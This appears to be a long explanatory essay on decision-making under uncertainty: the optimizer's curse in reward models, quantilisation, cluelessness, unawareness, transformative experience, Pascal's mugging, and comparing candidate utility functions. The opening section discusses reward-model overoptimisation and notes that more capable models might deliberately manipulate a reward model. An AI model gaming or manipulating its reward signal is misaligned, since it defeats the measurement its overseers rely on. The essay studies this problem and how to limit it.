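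The peak gain rose almost linearly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The result held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, as inconsistent raters might. The exact form of the curve is less certain, since ln *M* fitted about as well as its square root for the smallest proxy, though not for the larger ones. In either case, the peak gain grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

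Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model close to Ruth's equally uncertain flats. The true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and someone has to choose a response using *M* comparisons. If every response is relevant to the prompt, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

This gives two limits. With too little optimisation, the chooser doesn't fully use the information in the comparisons, and further optimisation stops helping if there are too few comparisons. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 increases the second limit by only about 37%. The formula implies that K should grow roughly in proportion to ln M.

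It sets a ceiling that levels off and never falls, so it can't by itself explain why true scores decline under heavy optimisation. That decline also requires the proxy to give high scores to some unusual responses that are bad. The experiments also used a model's preferences instead of people's, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating from their results, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately and more capable ones might be.

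### Choosing from the best fraction

If the highest score is the one most likely to contain a huge error, an agent may do better by not always choosing it. The mathematician Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this called *quantilisation*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned with AI systems whose utility function leaves out something people care about, such as a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

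A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of choosing each option in some ordinary way, such as by imitating what people usually do. It ranks the options by their estimates, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 10%, it picks randomly from the top-ranked tenth. Simon's satisficing also accepts options short of the best, but it doesn't limit which satisfactory option the agent picks, so the agent could still choose the one whose estimate has the largest hidden error.

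The guarantee follows from the way a quantiliser chooses. Each option it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and each option it drops becomes impossible. (An option at the cut-off may be only partly kept.) If *b*(*o*) is an option's base probability, its new probability is therefore at most *b*(*o*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*o*) be any harm that the estimates overlook, with *c*(*o*) never negative. Then

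expected harm under quantilisation ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

With *q* = 10%, the expected harm from quantilisation is at most ten times that of the ordinary way of choosing, however wrong the estimates are. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which options cause it. Among all methods that keep every option's probability within 1/*q* times its base probability, quantilisation also gives the highest expected estimate, because it gives as much probability as it can to the options with the highest estimates.

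Suppose Ruth applies this to the website's 10,000 flats, with a uniform base distribution. If she picks at random from the top 1%, about 5% of the candidates are there because of a blunder. The average true value of her choice is about 1.8, compared with less than 0.1 if she takes the flat with the top score. If she picks from the top 0.1%, almost half of the candidates are there because of a blunder, and the average falls to about 1.3. A stricter choice can therefore do worse than a looser one, and to find the best *q* she would need to know roughly how common blunders are.

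She would get almost the same protection by looking at 100 random flats and taking the best, since no flat's chance of being chosen can be more than 100 times its chance of being picked in a single random draw. This is one reason why keeping the best of a few responses from a language model is less dangerous than keeping the best of thousands.

Quantilisation gives up value when the estimates are good. Without blunders, the flat with the highest of the 10,000 scores would have been worth 2.7 on average, and a random choice from the top 1% only about 1.9. The loss is greater if success depends on finding one exceptional option. If an ordinary way of choosing produced a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, quantilising with *q* = 1% would produce one at most once in ten million.

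The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in a thousand choices from it is disastrous, picking from the top 1% could raise the risk to one in ten. The risk can also grow over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires a particular pair of choices, and the agent quantilises each separately with *q* = 10%, the pair can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the disaster requires six particular choices, it can become a million times as likely.

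## When outcomes cannot be foreseen or ranked

Correcting an estimate for error requires an estimate to start from, and in some decisions people have nothing better than a guess. An act may affect people thousands of years from now or lead to something nobody has thought of. It may change a person in ways they can't imagine, or offer a tiny chance of something enormously valuable. Better estimates would help with some of these problems but not all.

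### Effects that don't fade

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about the consequences of our acts. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument. Many acts, both important and trivial, affect who will be born later. Everything those people do, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of the original act. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so if only consequences matter, we have almost no idea what we should do.

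In *Cluelessness*, Greaves shows how little it takes to start such a chain. Someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes when both of them reach every later point on their journeys, which slightly delays or advances other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive.

The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation, which counts against some philosophers' hope that such effects fade. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to reject another hope, that the good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose that each effect is equally likely to add or subtract 1, independently of the others. The average distance of the total from zero is about √(2*n*/π) for *n* effects, so it is about 8 after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000. The chance that 10,000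 effects cancel exactly is less than 1%. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh it, so we can't be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better.

Greaves argues that this doesn't matter to someone who maximises *expected* value. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an outcome worth −10¹². This lowers the expected value of helping by 1,000. But for every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Walking past therefore loses 1,000 as well, and helping is still better by 1. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*, where no research could remove the huge prediction errors, but they give no reason to favour either option.

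Her argument relies on a *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give two possibilities equal probability if we have no more reason to expect one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we could give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each, but we could also list ten colours and give red one tenth. Greaves replies that the principle fails only when it's unclear how to divide up the possibilities, and that the two stories about the dictator are exact mirror images. She adds that medical statistics often rely on a similar assumption, so someone who rejected it completely would have no grounds for trusting a diagnostic test. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concludes that we can't defend the principle independently but can't reason about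 practical matters without it.

*Clues for Consequentialists* replies that, statistically, some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of any single act. That tendency is also a reason to follow rules when we can't foresee what an act will do.

### When the reasons conflict

The stories about the old lady cancel out because they are mirror images. Greaves thinks many decisions lack this symmetry. We may have some reasons to expect better long-run effects from one option, different reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this *complex cluelessness*.

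Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators credit it with the children's lives it saves. But saving children also affects population size, because they may have children themselves and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. A larger population could speed up technological progress or use up scarce resources. The arguments for these effects are different in kind, so the principle of indifference doesn't require us to treat them as equally strong.

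*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns values to the outcomes in a similar case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can support either the bednets or a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bednets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The future is worth 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out.

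| | Resources last | Resources run out |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to bednets | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Donate to wishes | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1 − 100 = −99 |

Suppose that the chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for wishes. The expected value of that donation is then 0.7 × 51 − 0.3 × 99 = 6. If the donor pays for bednets, the chance is *p*, and the expected value is

60 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 60 − 150p

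The evidence is consistent with any value of *p* from 30% to 80%, so the expected value of the bednets could be anywhere from 15 (at 30%) to −60 (at 80%). The bednets are a better donation than the wishes if *p* is below 36%, and a worse one if it is above. The bednets are worth more in both columns, but they may be the worse choice because they may make the second column more likely.

The wishes are better if the donor uses 55%, the middle of the range, and the bednets are better at 35%, but the evidence doesn't favour 55% over 35%. Greaves considers a sceptic who says that a rational person settles on some probability and acts on it. This produces a decision, but two people with the same evidence could settle on different probabilities and make opposite choices. If the donor keeps the whole range instead, neither donation ranks above the other, so a person who can rank every outcome may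 still have incomplete preferences among options. Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that this undermines many of effective altruists' rankings of causes, given a permissive rule for choosing under such uncertainty.

Better forecasts could settle the donor's choice. If research showed that *p* was at most 35%, the bednets would be worth at least 7.5 and would be the better choice throughout the range. This example fixes the value of each outcome, so only the predictions can be wrong. In reality, people also disagree about whether a larger population is good in itself, which is a question of evaluation that better forecasts wouldn't answer. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that deep uncertainty also makes it doubtful that we can know the outcomes' values, but they leave this out of their model.

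Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, is more optimistic about finding the evidence. He distinguishes *sensitive* causes, which have their effect only if countless other details are just right, from *insensitive* ones, which have it in a wide range of conditions. If a bednet saves a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader, the bednet is a sensitive cause of the harm that leader does. We can't predict such effects, and Friederich thinks we can ignore them as simple cluelessness. Insensitive effects recur, so we can study them. GiveWell examined whether bednets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent work. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

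This works best for harms that appear within a few years. Friederich answers the worry about population by pointing out that child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen for decades, although some writers predicted ecological collapse. These declines are good evidence against those predictions but weak evidence about the next thousand years.

In 2020 Greaves suggested choosing projects for their long-term effects from the start, such as efforts to prevent human extinction. Friederich objects that these projects raise the same problem. For example, research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could limit global warming, but it could also weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make war less destructive, but it could also make a first strike more tempting, because the victim would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with. Testing these projects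 on a small scale is also harder than studying bednets that people already use.

### Setting aside what we're clueless about

Many people would say the donor should ignore the distant future and choose the bednets, because saving a child is clearly better than granting a wish. Kollin and colleagues call this *bracketing* and develop two versions. The *bottom-up* version sets aside every individual for whom we can't tell which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The *top-down* version looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell which option is better overall. Whether they recommend the bednets depends on the range for *p*. The future is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 if the donor pays for wishes and 50 − 150*p* if the donor pays for bednets. If the whole range is at or above 30%, the bednets are never better for the future, so we can't set it aside.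 But if the range is 20% to 80%, the future with bednets could be worth anywhere from 20 to −70. We then couldn't tell which donation is better for future people, and both versions would recommend the bednets.

The two versions can disagree when effects on different people are linked. Suppose a project will give 20 to either Ann or Bob and take 10 from the other, and the probability that Ann gains is somewhere between 20% and 80%. We can't tell whether Ann should expect to gain or lose, and the same is true of Bob. Under the bottom-up version, we therefore set them both aside and choose an alternative that gives Carol 1 and does nothing for Ann or Bob. Yet the project produces a total gain of 10 whoever wins, which is 9 more than the alternative. Under the top-down version, we consider all three people together and choose the project. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down version for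 this kind of reason, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle, placing A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues propose a way to plan a series of choices so that nobody loses value by following such a ranking. Bracketing still doesn't estimate the long-run effects that worried the donor. Someone who cares about future people as much as present ones needs a further reason to leave those effects out.

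Greaves notes that ordinary decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, also involve conflicting reasons with no agreed weights. Most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She suggests that donors may be taking their discomfort too seriously, or that it has some other cause. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

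### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The donor at least knew that resources might run out. An agent who hasn't thought of a possibility can't give it even a rough probability. Economists and philosophers call this *unawareness*.

Suppose Ruth gives the software firm a 60% chance of thriving and a 40% chance of failing. A friend then mentions that a foreign company might buy it and move its work abroad, which had never occurred to her. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, Ruth should make room for the new possibility by lowering the probabilities of the old ones without changing their ratio. If she thinks a takeover is 20% likely, the chance of thriving falls to 48% and the chance of failing to 32%, which keeps the ratio at three to two.

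In 2021 the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued that this rule doesn't always hold. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the partner and the friend are having an affair, not just a friendship. Then somebody points out that the two might be planning a surprise party. This innocent explanation makes an affair less likely compared with friendship, so the ratio between these old possibilities should change. Ruth likewise can't assume that her three-to-two ratio will stay the same after the news, because the firm's attractiveness to a buyer may be evidence about its products.

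Ruth can prepare for surprises by adding a *catch-all*, an outcome called "something else". In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to agents who know that they may be unaware of something and who assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. Suppose that each job has a probability *c* of leading to something else, and that the average utility of those unknown outcomes is *h* for the hospital and *f* for the firm. The expected utilities are then

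Hospital: (1 − c) × 0.7 + c × h

Firm: (1 − c) × 0.6 + c × f

The firm is the better choice only if *f* exceeds *h* by more than 0.1 × (1 − c)/c.

| Chance of something else | How much better the firm's surprises must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.011 |

If surprises are unlikely, Ruth can choose the hospital without knowing much about them. To change her choice, the firm's surprises would have to be better than the hospital's by almost the whole difference between the failed firm and the thriving one. Including a catch-all can also remind her to keep some savings or to avoid a contract that she can't leave. But if most of what matters is in the catch-all, a slight difference between *f* and *h* decides the choice, and she has no good way to estimate either, because she can't imagine "something else", compare it with a gamble or score its features.

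DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to help everyone, however distant, can't rank two projects by expected value, because that value has to include possibilities they haven't thought of. Not every gap in awareness has this effect. Someone betting on a die is unaware of most of the ways it could tumble, but they care only about which face lands upward. A person who cares about everyone's welfare throughout the future can't ignore the details in this way.

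We could treat the unknown effects of two projects as cancelling out, as Greaves does with the mirror-image stories. But each consequence we discover can change what we expect from those we haven't discovered. If past discoveries suggest different conclusions, we again have conflicting reasons with no clear weights.

A critic can answer that everyone decides with an incomplete list of possibilities, yet we don't usually conclude that all choices are equally unjustified. The argument therefore needs a threshold for when a list is too incomplete to use. One suggestion is that a list is too incomplete when the ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill the gaps. That seems true of many projects meant to affect the far future and false of Ruth's choice between two jobs, but many cases in between are unclear. The debate is still open. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited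 replies to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional one.

When Ruth leaves a takeover off her list, she makes a prediction error, because she in effect gives it a probability of zero. When she adds "something else", she also has to evaluate it, so she can make an evaluation error too. With research, she can move possibilities out of this catch-all and give them proper estimates, but she can't learn how many are left.

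### Experiences that can't be imagined beforehand

A person can also know which outcome they are choosing and still be unable to tell how good it would be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent fruit, can't work out from a description what it tastes like. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about, and having a child may be one of them.

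Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to have a child and tries to imagine her life as a parent. Paul argues that she can't know what it would be like for her to love that child, so she can't assign a value to the outcome by imagining it. This is mainly an evaluation problem, because even if Ruth could predict the baby's health, her income and her hours of sleep, she wouldn't know how parenthood would feel to her.

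The most common reply is that Ruth can use other people's experience instead of her imagination. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests treating the unknown utility like any other uncertain fact, which lets her calculate an expected utility without knowing what parenthood is like. Suppose Ruth gives life without a child a utility of 0.5. After talking to parents who resemble her and reading surveys, she thinks there is a 70% chance that life with a child would have a utility of 0.8 for her, and a 30% chance that it would be 0.1. The expected utility of life with a child is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which is higher than 0.5, so she should have the child.

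There is some evidence that people can predict their feelings more accurately from testimony than from imagination. In a 2009 experiment by Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they had seen his photograph and profile. People's errors in forecasting their own feelings are one reason to expect this result. The experiment did not test transformative experiences, but the advantage of testimony could be greater for experiences that are harder to imagine.

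Paul doesn't deny that statistics are informative, but she objects that someone who relied on them alone would be making one of the most personal decisions of her life without consulting her own view of what her future would be like. She suggests deciding instead whether to discover who one would become. But Ruth could value that discovery and still want to know how likely she is to regret it. Surveys may also be a poor guide for someone who is unsure, because most parents in them chose to have children.

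Changing preferences are harder to deal with. In another of Paul's examples, a person can become a vampire, and all their friends who have done so say it's wonderful. The friends may be honest, but they now have a vampire's preferences. Ruth could face a milder version. Suppose life with a child would be worth 0.4 by her present preferences and 0.8 by those she would have as a parent, while life without one would stay at 0.5. She can use the survey to predict both numbers, but not to decide which one to use.

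In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the preferences a person has at different times. If Ruth gives a weight of *w* to her later preferences, life with a child is worth 0.4 + 0.4*w*, which is above 0.5 if *w* is more than a quarter. She still has to choose *w* and put both sets of preferences on one scale, although a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Better estimates can therefore do much to solve the problem of not knowing what an experience is like, but they can't determine how much her present and later preferences should count.

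### Tiny chances of enormous value

In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal an enormous number of extra happy days. Suppose he promises 10¹⁸ days and Pascal thinks the chance of receiving them is one in 10¹⁶. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth far more to Pascal than the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more days. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007.

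The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can estimate reliably. If the real chance is one in 10¹⁹, the expected gain is only a tenth of a day. People can't tell these two probabilities apart by how plausible the promise seems. An error of one in a trillion, which would never matter to Ruth's decision about the firm, changes the expected gain here by a million days. Doubling the value of the promised reward also doubles the expected gain, so evaluation errors matter as much as prediction errors.

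One reply is that larger promises should be less believable. If the probability of receiving *N* days falls in proportion to 1/*N*, the mugger gains nothing by raising *N*, because the offer's expected value stays the same. If it falls in proportion to 1/*N*², promising ten times as much cuts the expected value to a tenth. For promises that concern other people, the economist Robin Hanson proposed such a penalty on the grounds that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others. The correction for the optimizer's curse can have a similar effect.

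These replies may be enough to deal with muggers, but some small chances are well supported by evidence. A research project could have a known, tiny chance of preventing a disaster that would affect billions of people. In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a certain modest benefit if the prize is large enough. An agent who maximises expected utility will be fanatical if utilities have no upper limit.

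Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to avoid this view. Suppose someone has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but multiplies the chance of receiving them by 0.999. That looks like a good trade, and so does each further swap on the same terms. After 50,000 swaps, the person has about a 2 in 10²² chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will otherwise die at once. Anyone who thinks this is worse than the original ticket has to reject at least one swap or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

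### Limiting utility or ignoring small chances

Someone can reject a swap by holding that utility has an upper bound. If no reward is worth more than a million ordinary happy days, a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of any reward is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Pascal can then keep his wallet whatever the mugger promises. On this view, the original calculation contained an evaluation error, because it valued 10¹⁸ days far too highly. There is also a theoretical argument for a bound, since Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's full set of axioms for rational preferences implies one.

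A bound is fairly plausible for one person's life, since a trillion years of happiness may not be worth a thousand times as much as a billion. It is harder to accept for the value of other people's lives. Suppose that the value of *N* happy lives is *N*/(*N* + *K*), which never exceeds 1. An extra life is worth 1/*K* when there are no others, but only a hundredth of that when there are already 9*K*. Whether Ruth should take a risk to save a thousand people could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. The bound also has to be low, because if it were 10²⁰ happy days, the mugger could still offer Pascal an expected gain of up to 10,000 days.

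Another proposal keeps utilities unlimited but treats very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the next day, which is about that size. Ignoring such small probabilities matches how people live and keeps their decisions from depending on probabilities they can't estimate.

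However, the result depends on how we group the possibilities. Suppose that Ruth ignores risks below one in a million and that each car journey without a seat belt carries a one-in-ten-million risk of an avoidable death. She would never wear the belt, although over 50,000 journeys her total risk is about 0.5%. She could avoid this by considering all the journeys together, but then she needs a rule for which risks to group. We could also divide almost any danger into so many detailed scenarios that each falls below the threshold. Another problem is that if two options are identical except that one adds a tiny chance of saving a life, the rule treats them as equally good.

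Better estimates would expose most muggers, and they might show that many ambitious projects have no realistic chance of success. But they wouldn't settle the disagreement about fanaticism. Two people could know that a project has exactly a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives, and one of them could still prefer to save ten people for certain.

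## Deciding with an uncertain utility function

A person who is unsure of their utility function can keep several candidate functions when making a decision. They can then average over the candidates, ask a question that narrows them down, or look for an option that is acceptable under all of them.

### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose Ruth has stayed at the hospital, which now offers to make her a ward manager. The function *u*₁ describes her preferences if she mainly wants influence over how the ward runs from her work, and *u*₂ describes them if she mainly wants time with patients. She thinks *u*₁ is 60% likely to be correct.

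| Post | *u*₁ (60%) | *u*₂ (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Staff nurse | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

By this method, she should become a manager. If she could first find out which function was right, she would choose the manager's post under *u*₁ and the nurse's under *u*₂, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so finding out is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2 to her. A trial month as manager might give her only a hint. If the hint were right 80% of the time and she followed it, her expected utility would be 7.84, so the trial would be worth 1.84.

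These sums assume that one unit of *u*₁ is worth as much as one unit of *u*₂. But a utility function has no natural unit, so doubling every number in *u*₂ leaves its preferences unchanged. The nurse's post then averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8 and easily beats the manager's. (Adding a constant to *u*₂ does no harm, because it raises both averages equally.)

Putting probabilities on the unit doesn't solve this. A commenter on *An Attempt at Preference Uncertainty Using VNM*, an essay about averaging over moral theories, imagines someone who thinks one function's unit is equally likely to be worth twice the other's or half of it. If Ruth believes this and fixes the unit of *u*₁ at 1, the unit of *u*₂ averages (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, and the nurse's post scores 6.4 to the manager's 6. If she fixes the unit of *u*₂ at 1 instead, the unit of *u*₁ averages 1.25, and the manager's post scores 7.5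 to the nurse's 6.2, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Another commenter suggested the geometric mean, which makes the units equal either way, but a critic replied that this hides the problem without explaining its cause.

### Looking for a common unit

A *normalisation* rescales each function by a measure of how spread out its values are. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes two versions. One sets the distance from a function's lowest value to its highest at 1. The other sets the distance from its average value to its highest at 1, which is the distance someone would gain by taking the best option instead of a random one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for a third version, which gives every function the same variance, on the grounds that this gives them all "equal say".

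With only two posts, the three methods agree. Each makes the gap between the posts equally large on both functions, so Ruth should follow whichever function is more likely. Suppose the hospital also offers her a third post, in its billing office, which scores −20 on *u*₁ and 0 on *u*₂. The table shows how likely *u*₁ has to be before Ruth should become a manager.

| What the method equalises | Two posts | Billing job added | Ten such billing jobs added |
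|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Average to highest | 50% | 75% | 82% |
| Variance | 50% | 82% | 86% |

Ruth would never take the billing job, since the nurse's post is better on both functions. Yet the offer changes her choice from manager to nurse under every method. The billing job's terrible score stretches the scale of *u*₁, which makes the gap between the other two posts look small, and *u*₁ is only 60% likely, so its preference no longer decides the choice. She could normalise over all the jobs in the world instead of those on offer, but then she would have to decide what counts as a separate job.

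In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that if a normalisation never picks an option that every function ranks below another, and no single function dictates the result, then irrelevant options can affect it. Such a normalisation also can't be immune to lying, which matters when the functions belong to different people who might exaggerate. Armstrong looked for a principled method with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and says that in a certain sense the work failed. A later proposal, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, still lists honest reporting among the properties it may or may not have.

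*An Attempt at Preference Uncertainty* objects to normalisation schemes altogether, calling them a cop-out because they produce a unit without reference to what the person cares about. On this view, Ruth should judge directly how bad it would be to give up influence if that is what she wants, compared with giving up her patients if they are what she wants.

She could answer with a version of the standard gamble. Suppose she would be indifferent between the posts if *u*₁ were 70% likely. The gap between them on *u*₁ is 6, so the gap *g* on *u*₂, in the same units, must satisfy 0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × *g*. This gives *g* = 14 instead of 8, so at her actual 60% she should stay a nurse.

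A commenter replied that people may have several moral theories in mind and no idea how their scales compare. The author answered that someone with no view at all can use any scale, and that someone who feels uneasy about a scale must have a view after all. That seems right, but a person can feel uneasy about a scale without knowing what number to use instead. Ruth needs only a rough number. At 60%, the nurse's post is the better choice whenever *g* is above 9, so she only has to judge whether wrongly giving up her patients would be more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly giving up influence.

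### Asking the most useful question

A question about someone's preferences is worth asking only if the answer could change what they do. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr built an elicitation method on this principle. It starts with a probability distribution over the person's utility function, which might come from the answers of similar people. For each possible question, it calculates the best option after each possible answer, and from these the expected gain from asking. It selects the question with the largest expected gain, updates the distribution with the person's answer, and repeats until the expected loss from recommending an option immediately is small enough.

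In Ruth's original choice between the hospital and the firm, the firm's contract was worth 0.6. Suppose an adviser knows only that nurses like her give the hospital life a utility between 0.4 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.65, so the adviser should recommend the hospital without asking her anything. The adviser can also ask whether her utility for the hospital is above some threshold, by offering her a choice between the hospital and a gamble with that chance of the thriving firm.

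| Threshold in the question | Expected utility after the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 |

The last question is worthless because even if Ruth says her utility is below 0.8, its average falls only to 0.6, which ties with the firm. The best question, at 0.6, is almost the same as the decision, because the contract offers a 60% chance of the thriving firm. Adaptive elicitation therefore helps little when there are only two options and the person already finds it hard to choose between them.

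Asking only questions that could affect the choice can save far more work when many options lead to the same outcomes in different proportions, as medical treatments often do. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which a utility might lie, so seven answers locate it to within 0.01. Fifty outcomes would take 350 questions. If only three of them could affect which treatment is best, 21 questions would be enough. The adviser would need even fewer if it were enough to know which side of a threshold each utility lies on. The saving depends on the starting distribution. If none of the earlier nurses disliked hospital life, the adviser may never ask the question that would reveal that Ruth does.

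Looking only one question ahead can also make the adviser stop too soon. Suppose a safe option is worth 6, and a risky one is worth 10 if two independent facts about Ruth's tastes both hold and 0 otherwise. Each fact has an even chance of holding. Learning that one holds raises the risky option's expected value only to 5, so neither question seems worth asking by itself. But if the adviser learns both, the expected utility rises from 6 to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. In 2002 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier treated elicitation as planning a whole series of questions, which handles such cases but takes much more computation.

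### What an assistant should propose, and when it should ask

An adviser can also learn by making proposals. Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules for an AI assistant that suggests alternatives to someone's current arrangement. Suppose the assistant can offer Ruth one of two new rotas, and she can refuse whichever it offers. Rota A has a 90% chance of being better for her by 1 and a 10% chance of being worse by 1. Rota B has a 40% chance of being better by 10 and a 60% chance of being worse by 10.

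If Ruth judges correctly, proposing A gains her 0.9 on average and proposing B gains her 4, although she will probably refuse B. An assistant should propose B if it aims for the largest expected improvement, or A if it aims to have its proposals accepted. Benavoli and colleagues call the second rule "corporate" because it would lead to many exchanges, and companies that charge by use profit from those. A third rule allows for the person's mistakes. If Ruth had a one in five chance of misjudging either rota, B would still gain her 2 on average and A only 0.7.

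The same reasoning determines whether the assistant should consult Ruth at all. Benavoli and colleagues assume that it cares only about her utility. If consulting her does not itself lower that utility, the assistant is unsure what she wants, and she never errs, letting her decide is always best. If the assistant is certain what she wants and she sometimes errs, letting her decide is never best. When each message lowers her utility, an assistant that is certain should never consult her, even if she makes no mistakes.

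A simulation tested the basic result with 1,000 people, each of whom supplied 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function never let the person decide, while assistants that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Keeping only the best estimate is dangerous because the assistant treats it as certain even when it is wrong.

### Questions that force a choice

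A question is less useful if the person can't answer it. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone who can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by σ or less. If she may say "I can't tell", she leaves some questions unanswered but makes no errors. Forcing her to choose makes her answers noisy, because her impression of each option's utility varies with a standard deviation of σ, as in Thurstone's model. She then picks the worse option 24% of the time when the true difference is σ, and 36% when it is half of σ.

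Ruth's choices can also be noisy when she sees the difference clearly but has two utility functions that disagree. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both really hers, and she weighs them as best she can when she has to choose. Her weight on *u*₁ averages 0.6 but varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The manager's post is better by 6 on *u*₁ and worse by 8 on *u*₂, so its average lead is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4. A change of 0.1 in the weight changes that lead by 0.1 × (6 + 8) = 1.4, so she will pick the manager's post only about 61% of the time. If one post were better by 6 on *u*₁ and by 8 on *u*₂, she would pick it every time.

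The two kinds of noise need different responses. If Ruth can't see a difference, a wrong answer leaves her at most σ worse off, and more time might sharpen her judgement. She may lose much more when her values conflict, and studying the posts more closely won't help.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that anyone collecting preferences should let respondents say that two options are incomparable. They support this with a mathematical model and simulations rather than an experiment on people, and real respondents might also use that answer to avoid a tiring question. Still, a questionnaire could offer both "I can't tell" and "they are better in different ways", since the two answers mean different things.

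### Ruling out only what is worse on every function

If Ruth can't put probabilities on her candidate utility functions, or has no common unit for them, she can keep the whole set. One rule excludes an option only if another option is better on every function. A stricter rule keeps only the options that rank first on at least one function. Applied to gambles, these rules are called *maximality* and *E-admissibility*, respectively.

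Suppose the hospital also offers a mixed post, half managing and half nursing. The last column of the table is for a different rule, described below.

| Post | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Kept by the first rule | Kept by the stricter rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Staff nurse | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Mixed post | 6 | 4 | Yes | No | 4 |
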